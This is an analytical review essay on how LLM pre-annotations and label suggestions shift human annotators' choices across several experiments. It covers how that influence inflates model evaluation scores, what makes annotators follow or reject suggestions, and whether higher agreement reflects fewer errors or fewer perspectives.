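Schroeder and colleagues took most of their material from 28 small-group discussions in New York City in 2022, in which residents talked about local resources and their decisions about COVID-19 vaccines. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for the themes, such as the influence of family, mistrust of vaccines and unmet needs. Five crowdworkers labelled each of 200 sampled excerpts without help. Other crowdworkers, again five to an excerpt, labelled the same excerpts with suggestions. Three groups saw GPT-4's labels, one as a plain list, one as a list credited to AI, and one as highlights in the answer form. A fourth group saw a plain list from Llama 3.1. The researchers also compared no help with a plain GPT-4 list on 200 excerpts from Boston conversations, which had their own set of 41 labels. Nobody worked in more than one group.

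The preprint reports 410 annotators, while the abstract that Schroeder and colleagues published in the conference proceedings reports 350. The design required 350 people because each received 20 excerpts, so getting five labels on each of 200 excerpts took 50 people in each of the seven groups. The preprint mentions that some tasks passed from one person to another, some people completed fewer than 20 excerpts, and some excerpts had more than five annotators. The 410 therefore probably includes people who did part of a task or whose labels the researchers didn't need. Either way, the main results use five labels per excerpt.

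The researchers measured what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose, at three levels of support:

| Annotators who chose the label | Without help | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three formats. Unanimous support for GPT-4's labels was highest when the form already had them highlighted. Annotators followed Llama's suggestions less often, and the majority choice among those who saw them matched Llama's label 65% of the time.

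These figures describe groups, and one person's choice can change a majority. If two of five annotators would choose a label on their own and one more follows the suggestion, the label passes the threshold. We can use the table's three rows to estimate how often individuals chose GPT-4's labels. The average number of votes per label is the share of labels with at least one vote, plus the share with at least two, and so on up to five. Without help, the last three shares add up to 0.72. The first two must each lie between 0.40 and 1, so the average label received between 1.52 and 2.72 votes out of five.

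Individuals working alone therefore chose roughly 30–54% of GPT-4's labels, and by the same arithmetic, those who saw the labels as suggestions chose 65–78%. The shift was at least 11 percentage points and may have been much larger. In the earlier copying calculation, it would correspond to annotators copying roughly a quarter to two thirds of suggestions, if they copied all of them equally often.

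A shift of this size can change what a research team concludes. One label marked people who said they had based their vaccine decision on data. A majority of unaided annotators applied it to 4 of the 200 excerpts, which made it the rarest of the personal motivations. When annotators saw GPT-4's plain list, a majority applied it to 19, which tied it with the wish to get back to normal as the second most common. A health department that read the unaided labels would conclude that data hardly figured in people's decisions. If it read the aided labels, it might decide to publish more statistics.

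Either count could be better. Unaided annotators had to keep 20 labels in mind and may have overlooked remarks about data. Or GPT-4 may have applied the label to any mention of information, and annotators may have accepted its suggestions. The majority rule adds to the uncertainty, because an excerpt counts as zero when only two unaided annotators chose the label.

The suggestions didn't save time. Unaided annotators spent an average of 54.3 seconds on each New York excerpt. Those who saw highlighted labels took 66.2 seconds, those with GPT-4's plain list took 78, and those with Llama's took 91.1. On the Boston excerpts the averages were 72.2 seconds without help and 84.4 with it. Schroeder and colleagues had expected the aided groups to be faster, but they had also asked these groups to rate the suggestions for every excerpt. The rating took time and could have hidden a small saving. It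 may also have made people pay more attention to the suggestions than they would in ordinary work, so the experiment may overstate how much suggestions usually change people's labels.

Aided annotators of the New York excerpts reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task and the community. The only objective check was two easy questions, mixed in with the excerpts, on which nearly everyone in an earlier trial had agreed. Annotators failed 11.6% of these checks, and the aided and unaided groups did not differ significantly. Suggestions evidently didn't stop people from reading, but the checks were too easy to show whether aided annotators understood the difficult excerpts better or only felt that they did.

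The experiment gives strong evidence that people choose a label more often when an LLM suggests it. It can't show how many of the changed labels corrected an oversight, because the excerpts have no answer key and nobody reviewed their own labels later. Everyone in a group also saw the same suggestions for each excerpt. Adding a group that saw deliberately different suggestions would show how readily people accept a label that doesn't fit.

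### How aided labels inflate a model's score

Research teams often evaluate a model against human labels. If the annotators saw that model's suggestions, the model is partly being compared with itself. The size of this effect depends on how the score is calculated. Schroeder and colleagues used F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's labels that match the reference labels, with recall, the share of the reference labels that the model found.

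F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose annotators working alone find a theme in 10 excerpts, and their labels serve as the reference. A model marks the theme in 20 excerpts, including 8 of those 10. Its precision is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.40, its recall is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.80, and its F1 is 0.53. Now suppose the annotators see the model's suggestions and accept 8 of the 12 they would not have chosen themselves. The reference labels now put the theme in 18 excerpts, and the model had marked 16 of them. Its precision rises to 0.80, its recall to 0.89 and its F1 to 0.84, although its labels have not changed.

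Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 New York labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the reference labels came from people who had seen GPT-4's plain list. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 with labels from people who had seen Llama's list. A team with only the aided labels could reasonably decide that either model was good enough to label the rest of its collection alone, but it probably would not decide this if it had the unaided labels.

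The averages hide large differences between labels. On health education and support, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. On talk of life after the pandemic, it stayed at 0.81 because GPT-4 and the unaided annotators already agreed. Some other labels that started low rose less. F1 went from 0.45 to 0.55 on unmet community needs, and from 0.13 to 0.40 on people's reflections about the conversation itself. Annotators seem to have rejected many suggestions for these two labels, so they weren't approving suggestions automatically.

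A defender of AI help could argue that the lower scores are the misleading ones. If unaided crowdworkers miss many themes, a good model will look worse than it is, and suggestions that help people find those themes will make its score more accurate. F1 can't show whether this has happened, because it rises both when a suggestion corrects an annotator's oversight and when an annotator copies the model's mistake. A high aided score therefore gives little assurance that the model is right.

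Suggested labels can also bias comparisons between models. If a team collects labels with GPT-4's help and then tests GPT-4 and Llama on them, GPT-4 has an advantage unrelated to the quality of its answers. Having separate people label a test sample without suggestions would remove this advantage, but it costs more and loses any real corrections the suggestions would have prompted. Schroeder and colleagues note that nobody would knowingly recommend grading a model on labels it had influenced, but they expect it to happen anyway as more systems ask people to review and approve an LLM's output.

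### The same annotators before and after

Different people worked with and without help in the conversation experiment. In the housing experiment, Francis and colleagues had the same people work alone first and then correct an LLM's pre-annotations. The annotators labelled how concerned each comment's writer was, which factors affected affordability, and what the writer thought was making matters better or worse.

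Besides the rise in agreement, the label distribution changed significantly, as did which labels appeared together on a comment. This second change is hard to explain by fewer slips alone. Annotators may have adopted the LLM's tendency to pair certain factors, or they may have learned, after a round of practice, that some factors usually belong together.

Because the same people annotated in both rounds, the higher agreement in the second can't be due to a more like-minded set of annotators. But everyone received help second, after they had practised the task and perhaps formed firmer ideas about what the labels meant, which could also have raised agreement. Practice barely affected agreement in the study by Markiewicz and colleagues, but people who begin with vague labels may learn faster from each other's questions or from revised instructions than the annotators in that study did.

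The material could also have changed. Francis and colleagues describe the rounds as two datasets, and a second set with plainer comments would be easier to agree on. Their partial answer is that the LLM's own labels did not shift in the way the annotators' labels did. If the second set had contained many more worried writers, or more complaints about a particular factor, the LLM's labels should have shifted too, so a difference in topics is unlikely to explain the new distribution. A difference in clarity is harder to rule out, because an LLM could give the same mix of labels to plain and ambiguous comments while people agreed only on the plain ones.

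The result is therefore good evidence that something about the second round changed how people labelled, and the LLM is the most obvious candidate. Whether it eroded the annotators' subjectivity depends on whether they would still prefer their earlier readings if they saw the comments again without its suggestions. A second group that did both rounds without the LLM would have shown how much agreement rises anyway. Having half the annotators start with the LLM and half without it would have separated its effect from the effect of order.

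### More frames, or more sentences

Belcavello and colleagues also gave help only in the second round, but reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested pre-annotation on FrameNet, a database of the typical scenes, or frames, that words bring to mind. Annotators choose a word, pick the frame it evokes, and mark the parts of the sentence that fill the frame's roles, such as who is moving and where to. Because several frames can be reasonable for the same word, the researchers looked at how many different frames people used instead of scoring them against a single correct answer.

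Five annotators with intermediate experience, all co-authors of the paper, worked on 12 Brazilian television news stories containing 311 sentences. Each first annotated about 60 sentences from scratch. Each then received new sentences pre-annotated by LOME, a parser built on a language model, and could accept, change, delete or add annotations. Every story has a version annotated from scratch and a version annotated with LOME's help.

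Belcavello and colleagues suggest that the rise in distinct frames per story, from 67.91 to 80.91, may reflect different perspectives on the same words as well as a greater number of annotations. Their figures for individual stories point mainly to the greater number of annotations. Three stories account for 143 of the 156 additional frames, and in each of them the unaided annotator left many sentences without any frame. In one, the number of sentences with frames rose from 3 without help to 20 with it, and the number of distinct frames rose from 12 to 83. In the other two, the number of sentences with frames rose from 13 to 23 and from 19 to 27.

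In the remaining nine stories, where the aided and unaided versions covered almost the same number of sentences, the number of distinct frames rose in five and fell in four, with an average gain of between one and two frames per story. Overall, the number of distinct frames per sentence covered fell slightly, from 3.80 to 3.74. LOME's help seems to have led annotators to cover more sentences, which is useful if the goal is to label every relevant word. But these results give little reason to think that annotators saw more possible readings in sentences they would have annotated anyway.

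The researchers also cite the edits as evidence that annotators kept their own judgement. Annotators accepted only 6.61% of LOME's annotations unchanged and deleted 19.68%. They altered most of the rest, which could mean replacing the frame or keeping it and correcting its roles. LOME filled in only about a third of the roles that the guidelines required, so an annotator who agreed with every frame would still have had to edit most of the annotations. The edit rate shows that people worked on the pre-annotations, but it is weak evidence of how often they rejected LOME's interpretation.

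Comparing the finished annotations is more informative. Belcavello and colleagues scored how similar two annotations of a sentence were in meaning, with 1 for identical. On average, LOME's annotations scored 0.63 against those of unaided people and 0.78 against those of aided people. Aided and unaided people scored 0.75 against each other. The researchers took this last figure as a sign that people still made their own judgements when aided. Interpreting it requires a baseline, which is the similarity between two unaided people who annotate the same sentences. If that were also about 0.75, aided annotations would be no less similar to unaided ones than unaided ones are to each other, so LOME would have had no effect by this measure. If it were 0.90, LOME would have changed people's annotations considerably.

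Only one person annotated each version of a story, so the experiment can't show whether help made different annotators more alike or less.

An older FrameNet experiment, which Belcavello and colleagues discuss, came closer to testing whether suggestions influence annotators. Rehbein and colleagues (2009) gave annotators no pre-annotation, a parser's output, or expert annotations with mistakes added. Pre-annotation improved quality overall, and people made the same kinds of error in all three conditions, which is some evidence that annotators don't absorb a tool's mistakes. But Rehbein and colleagues measured quality against one set of expert answers, so they could not tell whether pre-annotation led annotators to drop a second reasonable reading.

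### Where an event begins in a video

In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) had 18 volunteers from a university divide videos into segments and mark each segment as normal or abnormal (showing a criminal, accidental or catastrophic event). Each volunteer annotated five videos with pre-annotations and five without. To deal with the order problem that affects the housing and FrameNet experiments, half of the volunteers started with pre-annotations and half without, so that practice would affect both conditions about equally. Six people annotated each of the 30 videos, three with pre-annotations and three without.

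The pre-annotations came from a model that matches images with text. It grouped similar frames and proposed the groups as segments on a read-only timeline. To use a segment, volunteers had to copy it into their own workspace, where they could move its boundaries or change its label. The instructions told them to watch each video in full before dividing it up. Both requirements probably made it harder to accept the model's version without thinking. However, some volunteers said the pre-annotations were so good that they only had to review and submit them.

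Gutiérrez and colleagues compared annotations using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 when two people divide a video identically and around 0 when they match no better than chance. Consistency between annotators rose from 0.62 without pre-annotation to 0.67 with it. The volunteers' match with a consensus of annotators barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.64. The researchers concluded that pre-annotation had reduced random variation in where people placed boundaries and had not distorted their judgement. They reasoned that the match with the consensus would have fallen if volunteers had followed bad suggestions.

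This reasoning has a weakness, because the consensus pools the labels of all six annotators of each video, including the three who had help. Suppose one of the three unaided volunteers marks a disputed stretch as abnormal, while all three aided volunteers copy "abnormal" from the model. Four of the six have chosen "abnormal", so it becomes the consensus. Every aided volunteer matches it, and two of the three unaided ones do not. If the aided volunteers had split as the unaided ones did, the consensus would have been "normal". Copying can therefore raise the aided group's score by changing the consensus that the group is scored against.

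The near-equal scores suggest that aided volunteers weren't regularly outvoting the others as a block, which would have given them clearly higher scores. A smaller shift could easily have gone unnoticed. A fairer test would compare both groups' labels with the consensus of unaided annotators only, excluding the labels of the person being scored. With three unaided people per video, that consensus would be unreliable, so the test would need more volunteers.

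Using AMI also limits the conclusion, because it compares how people grouped the frames and ignores the labels they gave the groups. Two volunteers who divide a video at the same moment but disagree about which half is abnormal would still score 1. AMI is therefore suited to studying where people place boundaries, but much less suited to finding out whether a model has changed their view of what counts as abnormal, which is where cultural and personal differences would matter most.

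A further result suggests that volunteers adopted the model's segments. The researchers scored how much more alike frames were within a segment than across segments, with higher scores for more distinct segments. The average score rose from 0.28 without help to 0.41 with it, and it was higher in 25 of the 30 videos. However, they measured likeness with an image model from the same family as the one that had produced the suggested segments. Those segments were groups of frames that such a model treats as alike, so volunteers who kept them would get a high score almost automatically. Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge this bias and interpret the rise as standardisation, but one would also expect a rise if volunteers were following the suggestions.

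Even the balanced order doesn't fully separate the two conditions. Volunteers who started with help may have kept dividing videos the way the model did after the help was removed. Their unaided annotations would then resemble the aided ones, and the experiment would understate the difference. Comparing the unaided annotations of volunteers who started with help and those who started without it could reveal this, though 18 volunteers would give only a rough answer.

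In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, a later account of the experiment, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo draw a more careful conclusion. They call the experiment a pilot and say that they observed no large overall shift away from the consensus, and that the pre-annotations mainly affected boundaries "in this setting". That claim is easier to defend. When an argument on screen gradually becomes a fight, annotators may place the start several seconds apart without disagreeing about anything important, so little is lost if they all choose the same point. A split over whether the scene is abnormal at all is closer to the disagreement that perspectivists want to keep.

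### Comparing the experiments

| Study | Annotators and material | Suggestions from | Comparison | Difference with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | Crowdworkers; 400 conversation excerpts | GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 | Different people, same excerpts | On New York excerpts, majorities chose 81–87% of GPT-4's labels, up from 40% |
| Francis and colleagues | The same annotators in both rounds; housing comments | An LLM | Without help first, then with it | Much higher agreement; changed label distribution |
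| Belcavello and colleagues | Five trained annotators; 311 news sentences | LOME parser | Without help first, then with it on new sentences | 80.91 distinct frames per story, up from 67.91, mostly because annotators covered more sentences |
| Gutiérrez and colleagues | 18 volunteers; 30 videos | Image-and-text model | Same people on different videos, in balanced order | Consistency of 0.67, up from 0.62; match with consensus about the same |

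The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Only Schroeder and colleagues directly measured how often people chose a label because a model had suggested it, and they found a large effect. The FrameNet and video experiments counted frames and measured consistency, and neither result rules out a similar effect. In both, the similarity scores suggest that the finished work also moved closer to the model's. The two experiments also provide evidence that this movement can come with benefits, such as fewer skipped sentences and steadier boundaries. Whether it also had drawbacks depends on what the annotators would have said without the suggestions, which the experiments' designs give little information about.

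The experiments differ more clearly on time. In the video experiment, help cut the average session by 23%, from 190 seconds to 146, and 72% of volunteers were faster with it. On FrameNet, the average time per sentence fell from 14.96 minutes to 12.97, but annotation was slower with help in seven of the 12 stories. The conversation experiment found no time saving. *OATH-Frames*, by Ranjit, Joshi and colleagues, reports a far larger saving when language models helped social work experts label posts about homelessness. Annotation was 6.5 times as fast, but F1 fell by 3 points.

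The task itself may explain part of this. Someone segmenting a video has to find and mark each boundary, so copying a proposed segment saves several steps. Ticking a theme takes one click with or without a suggestion, so most of the time goes into reading and deciding. A large time saving on that kind of task would have to come from reading less, deciding faster or leaving some items entirely to the model. A team that sees annotation speed up sharply on a subjective task therefore has reason to check which of these happened.

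None of the named models is recent. Schroeder and colleagues used a GPT-4 version from November 2023, and both LOME and the kind of image model in the video experiment date from 2021. The effect could be larger with 2026 models, because annotators would accept better suggestions more readily and might stop looking for the remaining bad ones. But it could be smaller if the newer models' labels are closer to what annotators would choose anyway, since the suggestions would then change fewer of their choices. Annotators would accept a larger share of labels in both cases, so we couldn't tell from a high acceptance rate how much the model had influenced them.

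Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, compared people working alone, people with AI assistance, and AI alone on identifying which news reports describe the same event and extracting its details. They conclude that LLMs make effective assistants but poor independent annotators. Questions about news events have more settled answers than questions about vaccine motives or housing worries, since a report either gives a date and a place or it doesn't. An assistant can do well at such a task by finding facts that people overlooked, so its success there doesn't show how far the same help would move annotators on a question of interpretation.

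## What makes annotators follow or reject a suggestion

When Gu and colleagues gave experts an LLM's answers about terrorist attacks in the news, the experts used its answer for the country 92% of the time, but its answer for the location only 40%. Whether people follow a suggestion evidently depends on more than their general trust in the tool. Researchers have run experiments on the effort it takes to disagree, annotators' attitudes to AI, their expertise, and the quality of the suggestions.

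### The effort of disagreeing

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked each statement as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements themselves to control which ones were wrong and in what way.

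The researchers randomly varied three things. Half of the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they marked one as incorrect, while the other half could move on. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Half of the participants were also offered a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The results come from the remaining seven tables, which were the same for everyone and contained four wrong figures and three correct ones.

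Participants who had to type the right figure marked fewer figures as incorrect, probably because "correct" took one click, while "incorrect" also meant searching the table for a replacement. Survey researchers know this problem well from respondents who learn to avoid answers that lead to further questions.

In the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) emphasise that the extra work led participants to accept more wrong figures. But these participants also rejected fewer right figures, and their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those without the extra work. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The extra work made people defer to the AI more often, without making the data clearly better or worse.

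The same trade-off may not exist for subjective labels. Rejecting a correct emissions figure is a mistake, so discouraging rejection prevents some mistakes, which can offset the errors that annotators miss. But an annotator who reads the blender review as sincere when a model suggests "sarcastic" may not be wrong. Pre-annotation usually makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, so some of these annotators will accept the suggestion, and their reading will be missing from the dataset.

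The researchers propose having one group judge whether suggestions are right and another correct the wrong ones. This suits emissions figures, because any competent person should find the same replacement in the table, but it works less well for subjective labels, because the second group would supply its own readings rather than those of the people who rejected the suggestions. A team could instead leave the form blank, so that accepting a suggestion takes as many clicks as choosing another label.

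The bonus had no consistent effect, which matches Tversky and Kahneman's result with the wheel of fortune. Participants may already have been trying their best, or may have thought they had little chance of reaching the top 10%.

### What annotators think of AI

A week before the emissions task, the researchers surveyed people about their attitudes to AI and automation. They presented the task as unrelated to the survey, and 1,230 of those surveyed went on to do it. Those with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer figures, missed more errors and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Participants who hadn't taken the survey, more than half of the total, performed much like those with favourable attitudes.

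Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so something else might explain the link. For example, people who are sceptical of AI might also read tables more carefully. But the sceptics also rejected more correct figures, which fits a general readiness to doubt the AI better than it fits careful reading.

If the same pattern holds for subjective labels, annotators who like AI would give up their own readings more often, so the dataset would represent sceptics' views better than theirs. Age could have a similar effect, because participants aged 35 and over corrected more figures and missed fewer errors than younger ones. But we can't tell from a task with right answers whether younger annotators would also give up more of their views. Jacob Beck and colleagues raise a related concern that AI researchers, who tend to favour AI, might overlook errors when they check their own systems.

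### Expertise

Experts sometimes follow bad suggestions, even though they should find them easier to recognise. In *The LLM Effect*, an early experiment with GPT-4, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to analyse interviews about AI policy in India. The experts began by listing the topics that came up. Two worked without GPT-4, found 14 and 21 topics separately, and combined these into a list of 27. The other two started with GPT-4's list of 22 topics, mostly merged or removed topics, added few of their own, and ended with a combined list of only 12.

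All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these were missing from GPT-4's list, including the topic of policing and surveillance, which the experts defended firmly although it took up little of the interviews. The final list might not have included these five topics without the unaided pair. But with only one pair working each way, the difference between the lists could partly reflect who was in which pair and which interviews they read.

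Each expert then assigned the 20 topics to the paragraphs of two new interviews, one without help and one with GPT-4's labels as suggestions. Two experts started with suggestions and two without. The table shows each expert's speed and agreement with GPT-4's labels, corrected for chance. The researchers left out the fourth expert's speed because of interruptions.

| Expert | Agreement with GPT-4, without help | Agreement with GPT-4, with suggestions | Words per minute, without help | Words per minute, with suggestions |
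|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| B | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| D | 0.29 | 0.84 | – | – |

The experts' average agreement with GPT-4 rose from 0.44 when they worked alone to 0.72 when they saw its suggestions, and Choi and colleagues concluded that the suggestions had anchored them. But the increase was tiny for expert C and very large for expert D. The difference could come from the people or from the interviews, since A and C worked on one pair of interviews and B and D on another. B and D also agreed less with GPT-4 when they worked alone, so their agreement had more room to rise.

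In this small group, a large time saving wasn't a reliable sign that the suggestions had influenced an annotator's judgements. Expert C worked almost four times as fast with suggestions but agreed with GPT-4 hardly any more than before. Expert A gained little speed but agreed with it much more.

The experts in Gu and colleagues' experiment probably changed fewer of their answers. They used 212 sets of news reports to record nine details of each event for the Global Terrorism Database. They adopted 60% of the LLM's answers, and its help cut the time they needed by 25%. But when experts worked without seeing the LLM's answers, their own still matched them more than 55% of the time, so most of the answers they adopted may have been ones they would have given anyway. The difference between the two percentages is only a rough guide to the LLM's influence, because the 60% is the share of suggestions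 that experts selected and the 55% is the share of separately written answers that matched.

This also helps explain the gap between country and location. The database defines a country strictly, but a location can be anything from a broad region to a single site. When the definition is strict, experts and the LLM often reach the same answer independently.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested what experts do when a suggestion is plainly wrong. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the fair mark was 8, while others saw only one, so it was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had suggested the mark and others that an AI had.

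When the fair mark was 8, teachers' final marks were off by 1.4 points on average if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and by 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label increased the average error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the fair mark was 2, the average error was 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

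A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been off by 3 points in either case. On average, teachers therefore corrected only part of the error, whoever they thought had made it. No group graded the exercise without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from anchoring. It does show that calling a suggestion AI-generated can make experts less likely to correct it, depending on the direction of the error.

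Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the AI label's effect on harsh marks to teachers seeing the AI as more capable. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated human graders as more capable on average, for both harsh and lenient marks. The researchers also asked for these ratings after the teachers had chosen a mark, so some teachers may have rated the grader in a way that justified their decision.

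The effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology. It is less certain that these groups differ from other teachers, because the uncertainty ranges overlap for some comparisons. Still, the result for teachers confident with technology is consistent with the emissions experiment, where people who liked AI missed more of its errors. The result for humanities teachers would matter more for subjective annotation, since their usual marking leaves more room for interpretation.

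Experts can also give AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists did this, and that seeing AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average. Research teams therefore can't assume that hiring experts will solve the problem of influence, or that experts will benefit from good suggestions.

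### The quality of the suggestion

Annotators reject bad suggestions more often when they can see what is wrong. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of the errors where the researchers had changed digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what to count. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure in one table that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that emissions from electricity can be reported in two ways. Participants who lacked the necessary knowledge seem to have judged figures by how well they appeared to match the table, which led them to accept wrong figures and reject right ones.

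Tilman Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, examined suggestions of mixed quality on a more subjective task. Earlier work had reported no measurable bias among experts who saw suggestions, so the researchers tested people without training. They asked 21 social science students to label whether tweets supported government measures against Covid-19, opposed them, mentioned them neutrally ("comment") or were unrelated to them. Seven students worked without suggestions. Seven saw suggestions from BERT, a language model from before chat models were in wide use, which the researchers had trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. The last seven began with the same model's suggestions, then saw suggestions from versions trained on each student's own labels. The researchers excluded one student from this last group who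 had accepted almost every suggestion in less than a second.

Students with the unchanging model accepted 73% of its suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, while the other group accepted 68% and 69%. The researchers took this stability as a sign that students stayed critical, because growing trust in the model would have led them to accept more suggestions.

However, students with the same acceptance rate of about 70% may have behaved very differently. The model was right on 68% of the tweets that the researchers had held back from its training. If it were right on 68 of 100 tweets, a student who accepted all 68 right suggestions and 4 wrong ones would have an acceptance rate of 72%, as would a student who accepted 50 right suggestions and 22 wrong ones.

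The labels that students changed are better evidence that they were thinking for themselves. Students with the unchanging model changed "comment" to "unrelated" 99 times. In many of these cases the model's mistake was easy to spot, as with a tweet about Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit. But students also changed "comment" to support or opposition 88 times, so they were evidently willing to overrule the model when they had to interpret the writer's attitude.

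The researchers also mixed in 60 of the tweets that experts had labelled. On these, students who worked alone had an agreement of 0.48 after correcting for chance and matched the experts 71% of the time. Students who saw suggestions from the unchanging model had an agreement of 0.78 and matched the experts 91% of the time. This is not strong evidence that suggestions improve labels, because the 60 tweets came from the 200 that the researchers had used to develop the model. Its suggestions matched the experts on 97% of the 60, so a student could have scored 97% by copying every suggestion without reading the tweets.

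Students who worked alone labelled 40% of the new tweets "unrelated" and 35% "comment", while those with the unchanging model labelled 33% "unrelated" and 42% "comment". The model's most common mistake was suggesting "comment" for unrelated tweets, so students who saw its suggestions may have accepted some of these mistakes. But their percentages were also closer to those of the experts, who had labelled 27% of their own sample "unrelated" and 45% "comment". The students may have learned from the suggestions that the experts used "comment" broadly, which the research team would welcome because the definition was its own. With seven students in each group, a few people's habits could also have produced the difference.

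Neither experiment suggests that annotators adjust quickly to how good a tool is. In the emissions experiment, participants who started with three wrong figures treated the next seven much as other participants did. Perhaps they checked each figure afresh, or their opinion of AI was too settled for three examples to change it. They had to notice the early errors themselves, so anyone who missed them had no reason to distrust the tool. Both tasks were short, and months of daily work with one model could have a different effect.

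### Ways to reduce the influence

A team can remove the suggestion and have the model ask questions instead, as the Socratic assistant does. Teams that want to keep suggestions could disclose that they come from AI, ask for the annotator's label first, show several conflicting suggestions, or show how confident the model is.

Telling annotators that a suggestion comes from AI doesn't seem to protect their judgement, though they may have a right to know. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, majorities of annotators chose more than 80% of GPT-4's labels, whether or not the list identified them as AI-generated. In the teacher experiment, telling teachers that the suggestions came from AI didn't help them correct lenient marks, and it made them worse at correcting harsh ones.

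*WhoSaidIt* used the label-first order in a real annotation project, but didn't test whether it changed the final labels. The order also didn't remove all LLM influence. The annotators' guidelines drew on patterns that GPT-4o had found in the data, although experts reviewed and edited them. After annotation, a senior expert checked some labels at random and others because they differed from an LLM's. All the labels were yes-or-no, so changing one of these disputed labels always meant adopting the LLM's answer. The project limited this effect by keeping the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

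Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, used a similar order outside annotation. They asked 372 Danish doctors to make decisions about urinary tract infections before and after seeing a result, which they presented as either an AI prediction or a common dipstick test. Recording both decisions shows how much each doctor's decision changed. In annotation, it would also keep the annotator's first judgement in the dataset, even if they then copied the model's suggestion.

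However, the first labels may become less independent as the work goes on if annotators pick up the model's definitions from the suggestions they see after each item. A team could prevent this by having annotators label everything before they see any suggestions, but the suggestions would then save no time on the first labels.

Conflicting suggestions would leave annotators without a single answer to copy. The sarcastic-speech project gave its two phonetics students opposing explanations from two LLMs. The aim was to settle disputed labels, so the project doesn't show whether the students were more independent than they would have been with one suggestion. The method also depends on the models disagreeing, and annotators will see no conflict if both models miss a reading that some people would choose. A team could ask a model to argue for every possible label, but that might make a far-fetched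 reading look as reasonable as a common one.

Goulas and colleagues propose adding confidence cues in future experiments, but they didn't test them. Such cues would be useful if low confidence marked the suggestions most likely to be wrong. But in Gu and colleagues' tests, when news reports left out a detail, most models identified the omission only about a quarter of the time and otherwise made up an answer. A model that misses such an omission may not report low confidence in its answer either.

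It is also unclear what a confidence score means when the label is subjective. A score of 90% for "sarcastic" could estimate the share of readers who would find the review sarcastic, or the probability that "sarcastic" is the one right answer. An annotator who disagreed could be among the other 10% of readers under the first interpretation, but the second would suggest that the annotator was probably wrong.

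Explanations and background information may also affect whether annotators follow a suggestion. In October 2025, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered an experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, to test whether such information helps teachers tell good AI advice from bad. The experiment is designed to measure how often teachers follow each kind of advice and how much marks vary between teachers, so it could also show whether the information makes their marks more alike.

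## Whether higher agreement means fewer errors or fewer perspectives

Research teams often treat high inter-annotator agreement as a sign that labels are accurate. *When Annotators Disagree*, a paper on training models with imperfect labels, describes agreement scores as directly related to the probability of labelling errors and uses them to adjust training. This works when each item has one right label and annotators make errors independently. On subjective items, agreement can rise through correction or copying, so settling the dispute requires a measure on which the two sides predict different results.

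### Two groups and one post

Suppose equal numbers of newcomers and regulars from a gaming forum decide whether the post "Enjoy your last game, clown" is hostile. Working alone, 90% of newcomers and 30% of regulars say it is. Two annotators drawn at random from the whole pool agree 52% of the time.

Suppose also that each label has a 10% chance of being a slip, where the annotator records the opposite of what they think. If a share p of a group really finds the post hostile, the recorded share is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. The newcomers' recorded 90% therefore corresponds to a true share of 100%, and the regulars' recorded 30% to a true share of 25%. The slips pull both recorded shares towards 50% and hide part of the difference between the groups.

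| | Newcomers saying yes | Regulars saying yes | Gap | Agreement in the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 0.52 |
| Help removes every slip | 100% | 25% | 75 points | 0.53 |
| Half of each group copies a "yes" | 95% | 65% | 30 points | 0.68 |
| Half of each group copies a "no" | 45% | 15% | 30 points | 0.58 |

Removing slips widens the gap by a quarter but barely changes agreement, because the annotators are still divided. Copying the model's label halves the gap, whichever label the model suggests, and raises agreement. In general, removing slips that occur at rate e divides the gap by 1 − 2e, and copying at rate a multiplies it by 1 − a.

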